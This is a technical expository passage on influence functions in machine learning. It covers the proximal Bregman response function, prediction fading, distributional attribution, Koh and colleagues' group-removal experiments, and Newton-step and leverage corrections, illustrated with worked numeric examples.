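In further tests on a fully connected network, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap and a stronger weight penalty reduced every gap. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Greater width reduced the linearisation error, and depth had no strong effect, contrary to Basu and colleagues' findings.

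### The proximal Bregman response function

The fourth model in the series, which includes the first three changes, is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Bae and colleagues argue that this is what influence functions approximate in a neural network. Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum. For removing the example $z$, the PBRF gives the parameters

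$$\arg\min_\theta \left[\,\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta, \theta_s) \;-\; \ell(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{n\gamma}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2\right].$$

The first term penalises changes in the network's outputs on the training data. Write $y$ for the output on training point $i$ under the new parameters, $y_s$ for the output under $\theta_s$, and $\ell_i$ for the loss as a function of the output. The Bregman divergence is then

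$$D_i = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y_s) - \nabla \ell_i(y_s)^\top (y - y_s),$$

which is the height of the loss above its tangent at the old output. Common losses are convex in the output, so $D_i$ is never negative, and it is zero when the output stays the same. For half the squared error, it is simply $\tfrac12(y-y_s)^2$, and the training label drops out. For a classifier, it has the same effect as replacing the labels with the network's own predictions. If the spam filter gives a spam email a probability of 90%, raising this to 99% would lower the ordinary loss from 0.11 to 0.01, but it raises the divergence from 0 to 0.14. More training on the same email therefore brings no gain.

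The second term, the negative loss on $z$, lowers the objective as the network does worse on the removed example. The third term is the damping, which keeps the new parameters near $\theta_s$. It has a factor of $n$ because the losses are summed. Without the second term, $\theta_s$ would be the best solution, so the parameters move only because $z$ is removed.

The four-number example, with training stopped at 5 instead of 4, shows how the PBRF differs from retraining. The table gives the change in $\theta$ for two removals without damping. The last column compares two fully trained models.

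| Point removed | Retraining from 5 | PBRF | Influence at 5 | Fully trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3 | −1.67 | −1.25 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) leaves out the extra training that distorts the retraining results. Both of its signs are correct, and the influence estimate is close to it.

Bae and colleagues used influence functions to predict how removing one random training image would change a neural network's loss on test images. The table gives the Spearman correlation between those predictions and three references on MNIST.

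| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals per network, the correlation between two unrelated lists would fall between −0.44 and 0.44 about 95% of the time. The correlations in the from-scratch column are therefore indistinguishable from no relation, while those in the PBRF column are clearly above this range.

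Some of this agreement is expected, because the influence formula with damping and a Gauss-Newton Hessian is the linear approximation to the PBRF. The correlations mainly confirm that a linear approximation is good for a small change. More damping makes the approximation better. With extremely heavy damping, the PBRF would barely move, the influence estimate would match it almost perfectly, and both would reduce to a rescaled product of gradients. The PBRF is still useful for checking solvers and corrections, since it separates their errors from the noise of retraining. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses it instead of retraining as the reference for its group estimates, but a good score against the PBRF is not evidence that an estimate predicts retraining.

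### Is this still the effect of an absent example?

For a linear model trained to its minimum, the PBRF without damping or a weight penalty gives the same result as retraining without the example, because the tangent terms in the divergences add up to zero and the example's own loss cancels.

For a network, the PBRF describes a model that has already learned from the example and is then pushed to do worse on it. This can be far from a model that never saw the example. In the two-parameter model, removing the second point leaves the PBRF at $(2, 0)$, which predicts 0 for the test input, while a model that had never seen that point would predict 1. The point determined which perfect fit the model reached, but the final loss does not reflect this. In a real network, an early example might shape a feature that the network uses to fit later examples. The warm-start gap, often the largest of the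 five gaps in the table, measures how much the choice of starting point matters, though it also includes the effects of ordinary training randomness.

Bae and colleagues reply that most uses of influence functions do not need an exact answer about retraining. In one test, they gave random labels to a tenth of a set of MNIST images and ranked the images by the PBRF's estimate of each image's effect on its own loss. Checking the top 20% of the images found more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions performed similarly. For this task, the score does not need to describe a network trained without the wrong label. An exact answer about retraining matters more for claiming that a network would lack some ability if it had not been trained on a certain book, or for deciding how much to pay the book's author. The PBRF does not estimate the effect of leaving the book out from the start.

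Bae and colleagues continued training the same network twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and took the difference between the two runs. This removes the effect of training for longer, and both runs still use ordinary training losses. On four datasets, the Pearson correlation between influence estimates and this difference was 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for a single continued run and 0.85 to 0.98 for the PBRF. Influence functions therefore do give some information about the effect of removing an example late in training, when the comparison removes the effect of longer training.

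The counterfactual is even less clear when a model's own actions generate its training data, as in reinforcement learning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options and updates after each reward. If the first update is dropped, one can replay the recorded later choices or let the altered learner choose again. Rege gives an example in which dropping the update has effects of opposite sign in the two cases, and proves that one cannot in general recover the effect in the second case from replays. Standard influence functions and the PBRF hold the data fixed, so they correspond to replay. Rege concludes that one has to say which counterfactual an estimate approximates before asking whether it is accurate, and this applies to ordinary networks too.

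### How long a prediction holds

If influence functions describe a local change to an existing network, their predictions should be best immediately after the change. Schioppa and colleagues tested this by continuing to train saved copies of two networks. One was BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews, and the other was a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They reduced the weight of 32 training points, one at a time, and recorded the effect on 16 test points after every training step. The normal and altered runs used the same batches and dropout choices, so randomness could not cause differences between them. They repeated the test nine times with different points.

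For BERT, the influence estimates correlated strongly with the actual changes for the first few steps, but the correlation then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never high. With TracIn, which uses products of gradients, the correlation peaked at about 0.3 and then faded more slowly. The estimates for BERT also stayed predictive for longer when training used plain gradient steps instead of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

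Gradient descent can amplify small differences between two runs. In a direction with curvature $h$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the difference by about $1 - \eta h$. Positive curvature shrinks it, provided the steps are not too large, but negative curvature makes it grow. With $h = -5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the difference grows by half at every step and is 58 times as large after ten steps. Schioppa and colleagues prove a general limit. If $\varepsilon$ is the change in weight and $S$ is the sum of the learning rates so far, the distance between the runs is at most

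$$C\,\varepsilon\,S\left(1 + e^{2AS}\right),$$

where $C$ and $A$ describe how strongly the reweighting changes the gradients and how fast the loss and its gradient can change. With $A = 1$, the bound is about $8C\varepsilon$ at $S = 1$ and about $110{,}000\,C\varepsilon$ at $S = 5$. A bound of this kind allows divergence without proving it, so they measured the distance as well. It grew exponentially in both networks, with a fast phase at the start and a slower one after it. Once the difference is no longer small and proportional to $\varepsilon$, a linear estimate has no reason to hold.

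They conclude that influence functions should not be judged by retraining from scratch, and that the estimates apply only to a limited number of further training steps. This fits the PBRF well, since taking few steps has a similar effect to a penalty on distance. It also suggests using the estimates to correct wrong predictions with a little more training. For each wrong prediction, they found the 50 training points that most supported it, changed their labels to the correct one for the test point, and trained for up to 50 steps with extra weight on them. For BERT, this corrected far more errors than relabelling random training points that had the mistaken label. For the ResNet, whose influence estimates were poorer, the gain averaged only 2%.

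### Retraining as a random draw

Comparing an estimate with a single retrained network treats that network as the correct answer, although another run on the same data might produce a different network. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each run as a draw from a distribution of possible models. The effect of removing an example is then the difference between the distributions of models trained with and without it.

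One measure of that difference is *mean influence*, the change in the average result over many runs. Others are the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the results of one distribution must move to match the other. Suppose a network outputs 5 in every run when an example is in the training data, and 0 or 10 with equal probability when it is missing. Removing the example does not change the mean, but it raises the variance from 0 to 25, and the Wasserstein distance is 5. An analyst who looks only at averages would call the example unimportant, even though it makes the output predictable.

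In an artificial curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point changed the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour changed the average only modestly but made the outcome much less certain. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose images whose removal was predicted to make a network's output vary less between runs with little change in its average. Retraining without those images confirmed this.

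Randomness could also explain the poor results against leave-one-out retraining. Removing one example from a large dataset barely shifts the distribution, so the difference between two individual runs is mostly noise. Suppose the loss on a test point varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the effects of different training points on its average have a standard deviation of 0.001. Even a perfect estimate of those effects would have a correlation of only about 0.01 with the results of single retraining runs. Raising the correlation to 0.5 would require averaging more than 3,000 runs for each removed point. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". Using the same random seed for both runs may not help much, since the exponential growth that Schioppa and colleagues measured occurred even when they used the same batches.

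They also justify the formula without requiring a convex loss, using unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through the whole training run to calculate how a tiny change in one example's weight would alter the final parameters. They prove that if training settles in a local minimum, this derivative approaches the influence function plus a part along the flat directions of the loss. On a dataset of concrete strengths, the correlation between the effects predicted by unrolled differentiation and by influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the flat part barely affected the predictions. One can therefore train several networks, add the estimated parameter change to each, and treat the results as samples of what retraining without the example might have produced.

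Their theorem is consistent with fading predictions because it assumes that the learning rate shrinks towards zero and that training converges, whereas BERT's learning rate in the fading experiment was constant. The theorem also concerns an infinitesimal change in the weight on training data. It shows that influence functions approximate the derivative of training, but not whether that derivative predicts the effect of removing the data completely.

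A second proof models the trained networks as a Boltzmann distribution, in which parameters with a lower loss are more probable. In the limit where only the best parameters remain, adding the influence estimate is the best small shift for turning the distribution before an example is reweighted into the distribution afterwards. The proof assumes that the example has the same loss at all the best minima. This excludes cases where reweighting the example would make training favour some minima over others, because shifting each network slightly cannot reproduce that change in proportions. The change in the distribution is well defined even when training is random, unlike the change in a single network, but estimating it this way still depends on the example having mostly local effects.

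## From one point to a group: the 2019 experiments

Koh and Liang ended their 2017 paper by asking how a whole hospital's patients affect a model. Removing those patients can take away a tenth of the training data, but the influence function extrapolates from a tiny change in weight. In 2019 Koh and colleagues tested how accurate the estimate is for removals this large. They used logistic regression, so each retraining has one correct result.

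### Adding up single points

Removing a group $W$ means lowering the weight of all its points from 1 to 0 together. If $\hat\theta_{-W}$ is the model trained on everything else, the group's actual effect is $f(\hat\theta_{-W}) - f(\hat\theta)$. The derivation of the predicted effect is the same as for one point, with the sum of the group's gradients in place of a single $g$:

$$\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \sum_{i \in W} g_i \;=\; \sum_{i \in W} \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

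Each term on the right is the predicted effect of one point, so the group's predicted effect is the sum of its members' predicted effects. Because of this additivity, an analyst who has the predicted effect of every training point can estimate any group's effect by addition alone, whereas measuring the actual effect requires retraining the model.

Actual effects do not add up in this way. In the example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing the 10 lowers the mean by 2, and removing the 3 raises it by a third. These changes sum to −1.67, but removing both numbers lowers the mean from 4 to 1.5, a change of −2.5. The predicted effects are −1.5 for the 10 and 0.25 for the 3, and the predicted effect for the pair is their sum, −1.25.

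Without a penalty, the gradients of all the training points cancel at the minimum, so their predicted effects sum to zero. In the example they are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and −1.5. Because predicted effects are additive, a group and the rest of the data then always have equal and opposite predicted effects. Removing the 10 has a predicted effect of −1.5 and removing the other three numbers has one of 1.5, although the actual effects are −2 and 6. With a penalty, the sum is not exactly zero, but it is small if the data determine the parameters more than the penalty does. The helpful and harmful contributions therefore nearly cancel, so anyone who wants to pay contributors by influence cannot treat the scores as shares of the model's total value.

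### Three target functions

Koh and colleagues measured each group's effect on three target functions. The *test prediction* is the model's raw score for a test point, $f(\theta) = \theta^\top x_{\text{test}}$. The score is linear in the parameters, so its predicted effect can be wrong only if the estimated change in the parameters is wrong. The *test loss* is nonlinear in the parameters, which adds a second source of error.

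The *self-loss* is the total loss on the removed points themselves:

$$f(\theta) = \sum_{i \in W} \ell(z_i, \theta).$$

The change in self-loss measures, for example, how much worse the model would predict readmissions at one hospital if it had never trained on that hospital's patients. It is also related to cross-validation, a standard check in which researchers hold out part of the data, train on the rest and measure the loss on the held-out part. The average change in self-loss over all groups of a given size estimates how far the cross-validation loss exceeds the training loss.

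Self-loss is not additive, because the target function changes with the group. Write $g_W$ for the sum of the group's gradients. The gradient of the self-loss is also $g_W$, so the predicted effect is $g_W^\top H^{-1} g_W$. For a group of two points this equals

$$g_1^\top H^{-1} g_1 + g_2^\top H^{-1} g_2 + 2\, g_1^\top H^{-1} g_2.$$

The first two terms are the self-influence scores that Koh and Liang used to find flipped labels. The last term accounts for how removing each point changes the loss on the other. If the two points are identical, the total is four times the score of a single point, and for a hundred identical points it is 10,000 times that score. If their gradients are exact opposites, the total is zero. Each new group therefore requires a separate solve for $H^{-1} g_W$. If the target were instead the loss on a fixed set of points, the predicted effects of removing different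 groups would add up again.

### Why similar points should cause trouble

A random quarter of a large dataset looks much like the rest, so a model trained without it should be close to the original. The groups people want to know about usually share something, such as a hospital, an annotator or a source. The gradients of their examples tend to point the same way, and removing such a group can change the model a lot.

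Adding up the predicted effects of removing single points can badly underestimate the effect of removing them all. Suppose fifty spam emails contain only the word "escrow", no other email contains it, and the penalty has $\lambda = 1$. Training gives "escrow" a weight of 2.82. Removing one of the fifty lowers the weight by 0.016, close to the influence function's prediction of 0.015. For removing all fifty, the predicted drop is 0.77. The actual drop is 2.82, because without those emails only the penalty acts on the weight, so it falls to zero.

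An error of this kind could make the ranking of groups wrong, as well as the estimated sizes of their effects. Suppose the target function is the raw score of a test email that contains "escrow" and some common word. Another fifty emails might also have a predicted effect of −0.77 on that score because they contain the common word. If thousands of other emails contain it too, the actual effect of removing these fifty would be close to the prediction. The two groups would then have the same predicted effect, although their actual effects differ by a factor of almost four.

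Koh and colleagues cite proofs that influence estimates are accurate as the removed share of the data shrinks towards zero, but these do not cover a hospital or a prolific annotator that supplies a fixed share however large the dataset grows. They found more encouraging hints in older statistical work. Pregibon had noted in 1981 that influence estimates tend to be conservative, and a 1986 textbook by Hampel and others held that bold extrapolations are often still useful.

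### Building groups to break the estimate

The main experiment used five datasets, four of them from Koh and Liang's paper.

| Dataset | Question for the model | Training points | Features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Will the hospital readmit this patient? | 20,000 | 127 | 68.2% |
| Enron | Is this email spam? | 4,137 | 3,289 | 96.1% |
| Dogfish | Is this a dog or a fish? | 1,800 | 2,048 | 98.5% |
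| MNIST | Which digit is this? | 55,000 | 784 | 92.1% |
| CDR | Does this chemical cause this disease? | 24,177 | 328 | 67.4% |

Koh and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each dataset and used cross-validation to choose the penalty strength from ten values. Relative to the number of training points, the chosen penalty was 220 times as strong on Dogfish as on CDR.

They set out to make the influence estimate as inaccurate as possible, so they built groups that should change the model a lot. They used seven methods, and the first five each supplied 100 groups per dataset, with sizes spread evenly from 0.25% to 25% of the training data:

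- Points with similar values of one feature. They picked a feature and a training point at random, then took the points closest to it on that feature.
- Points from one cluster, after sorting the data into clusters by their features.
- Points from one cluster, after sorting the data into clusters by their gradients.
- Random points with the same label.
- Random points from the whole dataset, for comparison.
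- Points with large positive influence on the loss on a chosen test point.
- Points with large negative influence on that loss.

For the last two methods they chose six test points: three at random, and the three with the highest loss because developers are likely to want to investigate the model's worst errors. Each test point gave 100 groups with positive influence and 100 with negative influence, so these methods produced 1,200 groups. The other methods produced 500, for a total of 1,700 per dataset. MNIST has slightly fewer because each digit makes up only about a tenth of the data, so a group with a single label can't be larger than that.

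When choosing groups by influence, Koh and colleagues guarded against confounding group size with average influence. The top 1% of points has a higher average influence than the top 25%, so taking only the top points would have given small groups a higher average influence than large ones. They instead drew each group at random from a wider pool. For example, they drew groups of up to 2.5% of the data from the top 3.75%, the top 15% or the top 37.5%, so some small groups had a high average influence and others a lower one.

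They then retrained the model once for each group, leaving that group out. The smallest groups had four or five photographs of dogs or fish, and the largest had 13,750 digits.

### Good rankings, wrong sizes

The predicted and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order for every combination of dataset and target function, with Spearman correlations from 0.89 to 0.99. There were fourteen combinations, because MNIST has ten classes and so no single raw score to use as the test prediction. The result surprised Koh and colleagues, who had expected clusters of similar points to make the estimates inaccurate.

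The estimated sizes of the effects were much less accurate, with large absolute and relative errors. Removing groups of training data could also change the models a great deal. On the hospital data, the plot of effects on a single patient's raw score needs an axis from about −50 to 50, and a change of 5 is enough to move a prediction from 50% to over 99%.

The predicted effect usually had the right sign but was smaller in magnitude than the actual effect, so for most groups it works as a rough lower bound on the effect's size. A developer who sees a large predicted effect can expect the real one to be at least as large, but a small predicted effect is much weaker evidence that the real one is small. By contrast, Koh and colleagues point out that the influence function tends to overestimate the effect of adding a group of new training points, as it does for a second copy of the 10 in the four-number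 example.

The one exception to this underestimation was for groups with negative influence on the test loss. Removing such a group should lower the loss on the test point, but the predicted drop was sometimes larger than the actual one. This happened because the loss is curved, as in the four-number example with a test value of 3.

Part of this error can be avoided by using influence to estimate the new parameters and then computing the test loss at those parameters, as Koh and colleagues also did. In the example, the estimated mean after removing the 10 is 2.5. The loss at 2.5 is 0.125, so the estimated change is −0.375 instead of −1.5. The actual change is zero. This method requires computing the loss separately for every group, so its estimates are not additive. It reduced the errors for test loss but did little for self-loss.

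The estimates of the test prediction also ranked the groups well for test points with a typical loss, between the 40th and 60th percentiles, and not only for those the models got most wrong.

The choice of groups probably raised the correlations, however. The largest groups were a hundred times the size of the smallest, and each correlation covers all sizes. The change in self-loss is never negative and tends to grow with group size, so ranking by size alone might also have done fairly well on that target. Size cannot explain the results for test predictions and test losses, because two groups of the same size can change them in opposite directions. But 1,200 of the 1,700 groups consisted of points with strong predicted effects on some test point, and for 200 of those groups it was the test point in the main plots. This selection makes the groups easier to rank, as it did with the points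 Koh and Liang chose for their checks, so it is less certain that influence functions can rank groups with similar effects.

Koh and colleagues also repeated the comparison over a range of penalty strengths on the Diabetes, Enron and Dogfish data and on a random tenth of MNIST. Stronger penalties made the estimates more accurate and generally raised the correlation, since a strongly penalized model changes less when data are removed. However, developers normally set the penalty to make the model accurate on new data, and may not want to raise it just to get better influence scores.

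### Labeling functions for medical text

The constructed groups were a stress test of the method, but few people need to know what a random cluster contributes. Koh and colleagues therefore also studied two datasets whose points fell into natural groups according to their source.

The first was CDR, where the task is to read a sentence that names a chemical and a disease and decide whether the chemical causes the disease. One sentence reports that women who take replacement oestrogens after cancer therapy may have a higher risk of endometrial cancer, and the right answer is yes. The labels came from a method described by Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*. An annotator labels a sentence and explains the choice in ordinary language. A program then turns the explanation into a rule, called a labeling function, that can label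 any number of other sentences. An explanation might be that the word "causes" stands between the chemical and the disease. The function labels the sentences its rule applies to and abstains on the rest. The labels contain mistakes, but Hancock and colleagues found on three tasks that annotators could train equally good classifiers 5 to 100 times faster by giving explanations than by giving labels alone.

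Koh and colleagues took 28 of these functions and treated the sentences labeled by each one as a group. They estimated each group's influence on the test loss, then retrained the model without each group in turn. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 1.

They then tested whether a function's influence was related to its coverage, the share of sentences it labels, or to its precision, the share of its labels that are correct. Functions with higher coverage had more influence, but functions with higher precision did not. This was also true when they looked separately at the functions that give positive labels and those that give negative ones. They had to separate the two kinds because most examples in the data are negative, so positive functions had lower precision to begin with.

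Each function gives only one kind of label, which helps explain this result. Removing a function that has supplied thousands of "yes" labels leaves the model with fewer positive examples, so it answers "no" more often. It then does worse on the positive test sentences and better on the negative ones. Adding the two effects together would have hidden much of this, so Koh and colleagues measured influence on the two classes separately. A function with high influence here shifts the balance between the classes, but does not necessarily improve the model.

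Koh and colleagues suggest that people who write labeling functions should focus on coverage, although they add that their findings are not causal claims. Their experiment only removed existing functions, so it did not test how changing one would affect the model. Someone who tries to raise a function's coverage may write a looser rule that gives more wrong labels.

Two choices in the set-up also make the actual effects slightly artificial. When several functions had labeled the same sentence, Koh and colleagues included one copy per function and split the weight equally among the copies. If two functions had labeled a sentence, removing one left the sentence with half its weight, although it would have had full weight if the removed function had never been written. They also selected the 328 features once, using all the data, and kept them fixed in every retraining, so the actual effects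 leave out any change that removing a function would have made to the selection.

### Crowdworkers and the largest contributor

The second natural dataset was MultiNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence agrees with another, contradicts it or does neither. Its training pairs came from 380 crowdworkers, who received sentences from sources such as fiction or travel writing and wrote a sentence to go with each one. For "Met my first girlfriend that way", a worker wrote a contradiction in which the speaker did not meet a girlfriend until later. Each group consisted of everything one worker wrote.

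Koh and colleagues retrained the model once for each worker and compared the actual effects on the test loss with the predicted ones. The Spearman correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86 across different kinds of text. That was lower than for any of the constructed groups, perhaps because many workers had effects of similar size.

Unlike in CDR, the number of examples a worker had written did not predict the worker's influence. Workers wrote about 1,000 examples on average, but the most prolific wrote 35,000, roughly 9% of the training data, and had a large negative influence on the test loss. By the paper's definition, this means that removing the examples lowers the loss, so they were hurting the model. The plot of the workers' influence has the test loss on its axis, which fits this reading, and Koh and colleagues write in the appendix that this worker lowered performance on many kinds of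 text. In the main text, however, they write that retraining without the 35,000 examples made overall performance worse. They present this result as confirmation of the negative influence, but it would confirm it only if the model had improved, so "worse" is probably a mistake for "better".

The overall figure also hides differences between kinds of text. The same worker helped the model on fiction but hurt it on many other kinds, although they had written about the same amount of training data for each. Across workers, Koh and colleagues found that the kinds of text fell into two sets, and that a worker who helped on one set tended to hurt on the other. One set included fiction, face-to-face conversation and writing on the September 11 attacks, and the other included travel, government documents and letters. The number of examples a worker had written for a kind of text did not correlate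 with the worker's influence on it. A payment scheme based on influence would therefore reward different workers depending on which texts were in the test set, even if every estimate were exact.

Koh and colleagues suggest from these results that people collecting data this way should focus more on the quality of the examples than on their number. Their model is a weak basis for judging quality, though, because it classified only 50.4% of the test pairs correctly. Random guessing among the three answers would get a third right, and the creators of MultiNLI reached 64.7% with a neural network that started from similar word representations.

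The model ignores word order because it represents each sentence by the average of its words' vectors, which are lists of 300 numbers that capture some of each word's meaning. It scores the two sentences separately and adds the scores, so it cannot check whether the second fits the first. From a worker's examples, it can only learn which words tend to go with which label, for instance that sentences with "not" or "never" are often contradictions. A worker's examples may help this model only because the worker's word habits are common in the test set, and a model that compared the sentences might rank the workers quite differently.

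### Linear models only

All the models in the study were binary or multiclass logistic regressions. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) notes this focus on linear classifiers and contrasts it with its own work on large non-linear models. Koh and colleagues list non-convex models such as neural networks among the open questions, and researchers have since run group removal tests on neural networks.

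Another difference, besides the shape of the loss, is that the inputs to all the 2019 models were fixed before training began. Removing a quarter of the dog and fish photographs could therefore change the weights on the features but not the features themselves. The experiments could not measure the effect of a group that shapes what a network's earlier layers learn.

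## Why group estimates often rank well, run small and sometimes fail

In the 2019 experiments, influence functions ranked groups of training points by their effects nearly correctly but underestimated most of those effects. To find out why, Koh and colleagues compared the influence function with the more accurate Newton step.

### The Newton step

Suppose we remove a group $W$ and keep the other points and the penalty. At the trained parameters, the gradient of this remaining loss is $-g_W$, because all the gradients summed to zero before the removal. Its Hessian is $H - H_W$, where $H_W$ is the curvature that the group's own points supplied (the sum of the second derivatives of their losses). The Newton step treats the remaining loss as a quadratic function with this gradient and Hessian, and moves the parameters to its lowest point:

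$$\Delta_N = (H - H_W)^{-1} g_W.$$

The influence function's estimate, $\Delta_I = H^{-1} g_W$, differs from a single Newton step on the remaining data only in that it still includes the curvature of the removed points.

The idea comes from Pregibon's *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (1981). Pregibon wanted to find the observations that most affect a fitted logistic regression. Software usually fits such a model by repeating Newton steps until the parameters settle. Pregibon's shortcut, as *On the Asymptotic Distribution of Cook's distance in Logistic Regression Models* describes it, starts from the full-data fit and takes one Newton step.

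In the four-number example, the model is the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The table gives the change in the mean for three removals.

| Removed | Influence | Newton step | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.5 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 and 10 | −1.25 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The gradients for the points 3 and 10 sum to −5. The influence function divides this sum by 4, the curvature of all four points, while the Newton step divides it by 2, the curvature of the two remaining points. The Newton step is exact here because squared error is quadratic.

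Logistic loss is not quadratic, so the Newton step can be inaccurate. One example is the fifty spam emails that contain only the word "escrow", with a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ and a trained weight of 2.82. The table gives the change in the weight.

| Emails removed | Influence | Newton step | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.39 | −0.60 | −0.53 |
| 49 | −0.75 | −2.62 | −2.42 |
| 50 | −0.77 | −2.82 | −2.82 |

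At the trained weight, the model is 94% sure that these emails are spam, and each one adds only 0.053 of curvature. As the weight falls, the model becomes less sure of the emails that are left, and each one's curvature rises towards 0.25. The Newton step uses the lower curvature, so it overshoots. With all fifty gone, only the quadratic penalty is left and the Newton step is exact again. Breheny warns in lecture notes on regression that one-step approximations are usually good but can be far off when a single point has a very large influence.

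The Newton step's Hessian depends on which group is removed, so every group needs a new solve, and the estimates are not additive. Koh and colleagues left their two largest datasets, MNIST and MultiNLI, out of the Newton comparison because it would have taken too much computation.

### Where the error arises

Write $I^*$ for the actual effect of removing a group, $I$ for the predicted effect, and $I_N$ for the change in the target function when the parameters move by the Newton step. The error of the influence function then splits into two parts:

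$$I^* - I = (I^* - I_N) + (I_N - I).$$

The part $I^* - I_N$ depends on how much the curvature changes as the parameters move, and it is zero for quadratic losses. Koh and colleagues found that it was small on most of their datasets and somewhat larger on the hospital records. The influence function's total error was large on the same groups, so most of it must come from $I_N - I$, the difference between the Newton step's estimate and the influence estimate.

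That gap has two causes. The influence function uses the wrong Hessian, and it treats the target function as a straight line. To second order, the gap is

$$I_N - I \approx \nabla f^\top(\Delta_N - \Delta_I) + \tfrac12\, \Delta_N^\top\, \nabla^2 f\, \Delta_N.$$

Suppose we remove the 10 from the four-number example, and the target function is the loss on a test point, which is half the squared distance from that point to the mean. The table splits the effect into the two terms for two values of the test point.

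| Test value | Influence | From the change in the Hessian | From the curvature of the target | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

The change in the Hessian makes both effects larger in size. The curvature term is positive in both rows, because a convex loss always lies above its tangent. This term adds to the harm when removal raises the loss and cancels some of the benefit when removal lowers it. Koh and colleagues say this is why, in their experiments, the influence function underestimated positive effects on the test loss but not always negative ones. The argument assumes that the Newton step is close to retraining and that the third-order terms of $f$ are small.

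For the raw score on a test point, the curvature term vanishes and only the change in the Hessian remains.

### Leverage

For a single point in least-squares regression, the correction for the missing curvature is one division. Lecture slides from Dalhousie University give the exact change in the coefficients when one case is deleted, which in the notation used here is

$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta = \frac{H^{-1}g_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i.$$

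The numerator is the influence function's estimate. $h_i$ is the point's leverage, the share of the model's curvature that the point contributes in the direction that matters for it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015) describes leverage as the rate at which the fitted value at a point changes with that point's own label. In the four-number example each leverage is 1/4, so the estimated influence of the 10 is divided by 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, which changes it from −1.5 to −2.

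Leverage in linear regression depends only on the inputs. In a straight-line fit to five points with inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the point at 20 has a leverage of 0.984, so the influence function predicts only 1.6% of the change that deleting it would cause. *Linear Regression Diagnostics* (Welsch and Kuh, 1977) describes a similar case, in which an extreme point almost wholly determines the slope, and without it the slope "might be almost anything". The paper remarks that such a dataset effectively has two points. The extreme point may not look unusual in the fit, because the line passes close to it.

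When there is no penalty, the leverages of all the training points add up to the number of coefficients, so the average leverage is the number of coefficients divided by the number of points. A penalty supplies some of the curvature itself and lowers the sum. The same reasoning holds for logistic regression, where Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, give the leverage as

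$$h_i = \hat y_i (1 - \hat y_i)\; x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i,$$

with $\hat y_i$ for the predicted probability. Dividing the influence estimate by $1 - h_i$ gives the Newton step for removing one point. In the hospital data, with 127 features and 20,000 patients, the average leverage is below 1%, and the correction is negligible for most patients. The Enron spam data have 3,289 features and 4,137 emails, so the average could be as high as 80% if the penalty were very weak.

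Rubinstein and Hopkins tested how the numbers of training points and features affect accuracy by drawing smaller and smaller samples from a set of 40,000 film reviews, each represented by 512 features. Influence estimates were accurate when there were many more reviews than features and got worse as the sample shrank. On the dog and fish photographs, where there are more features than training points, the estimates became accurate only under strong regularisation.

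A group can supply different shares of the curvature in different directions. It is always possible to choose directions along which the curvature of the whole dataset and the curvature of the group can be compared one at a time. Let $s_j$ be the group's share in direction $j$, and let $a_j$ be the part of its predicted effect on a raw score that comes through that direction. The result that Koh and colleagues prove for raw scores is then equivalent to

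$$I = \sum_j a_j, \qquad I_N = \sum_j \frac{a_j}{1 - s_j}.$$

The influence function gives every direction a factor of 1. The Newton step uses a factor of 1.01 where the group supplies 1% of the curvature, 1.33 where it supplies 25%, 5 where it supplies 80% and 100 where it supplies 99%. Influence estimates tend to be too small because the Newton factors are all at least 1. They are always too small if all the $a_j$ have the same sign. If some are positive and others negative, the larger factors can apply to either the positive or the negative terms, so the estimate can also be too large.

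### Groups of one size from a mean

For a mean, there is only one direction, and every point supplies the same curvature. A group that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data supplies exactly the share $\alpha$, so

$$I^* = \frac{I}{1-\alpha}.$$

For a mean, the influence function underestimates the effect of removing any group of a given size by the same factor, so it ranks groups of that size perfectly, however large the groups are. For example, there are six ways to remove two of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The predicted change in the mean is exactly half the actual change for all six, so the Spearman correlation is 1 although every estimate is 50% too small.

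The estimates can rank groups of different sizes in the wrong order. The predicted effect is −1.5 for removing the 10 alone and −1.25 for removing the 3 and the 10 together, but the actual effects are −2 and −2.5.

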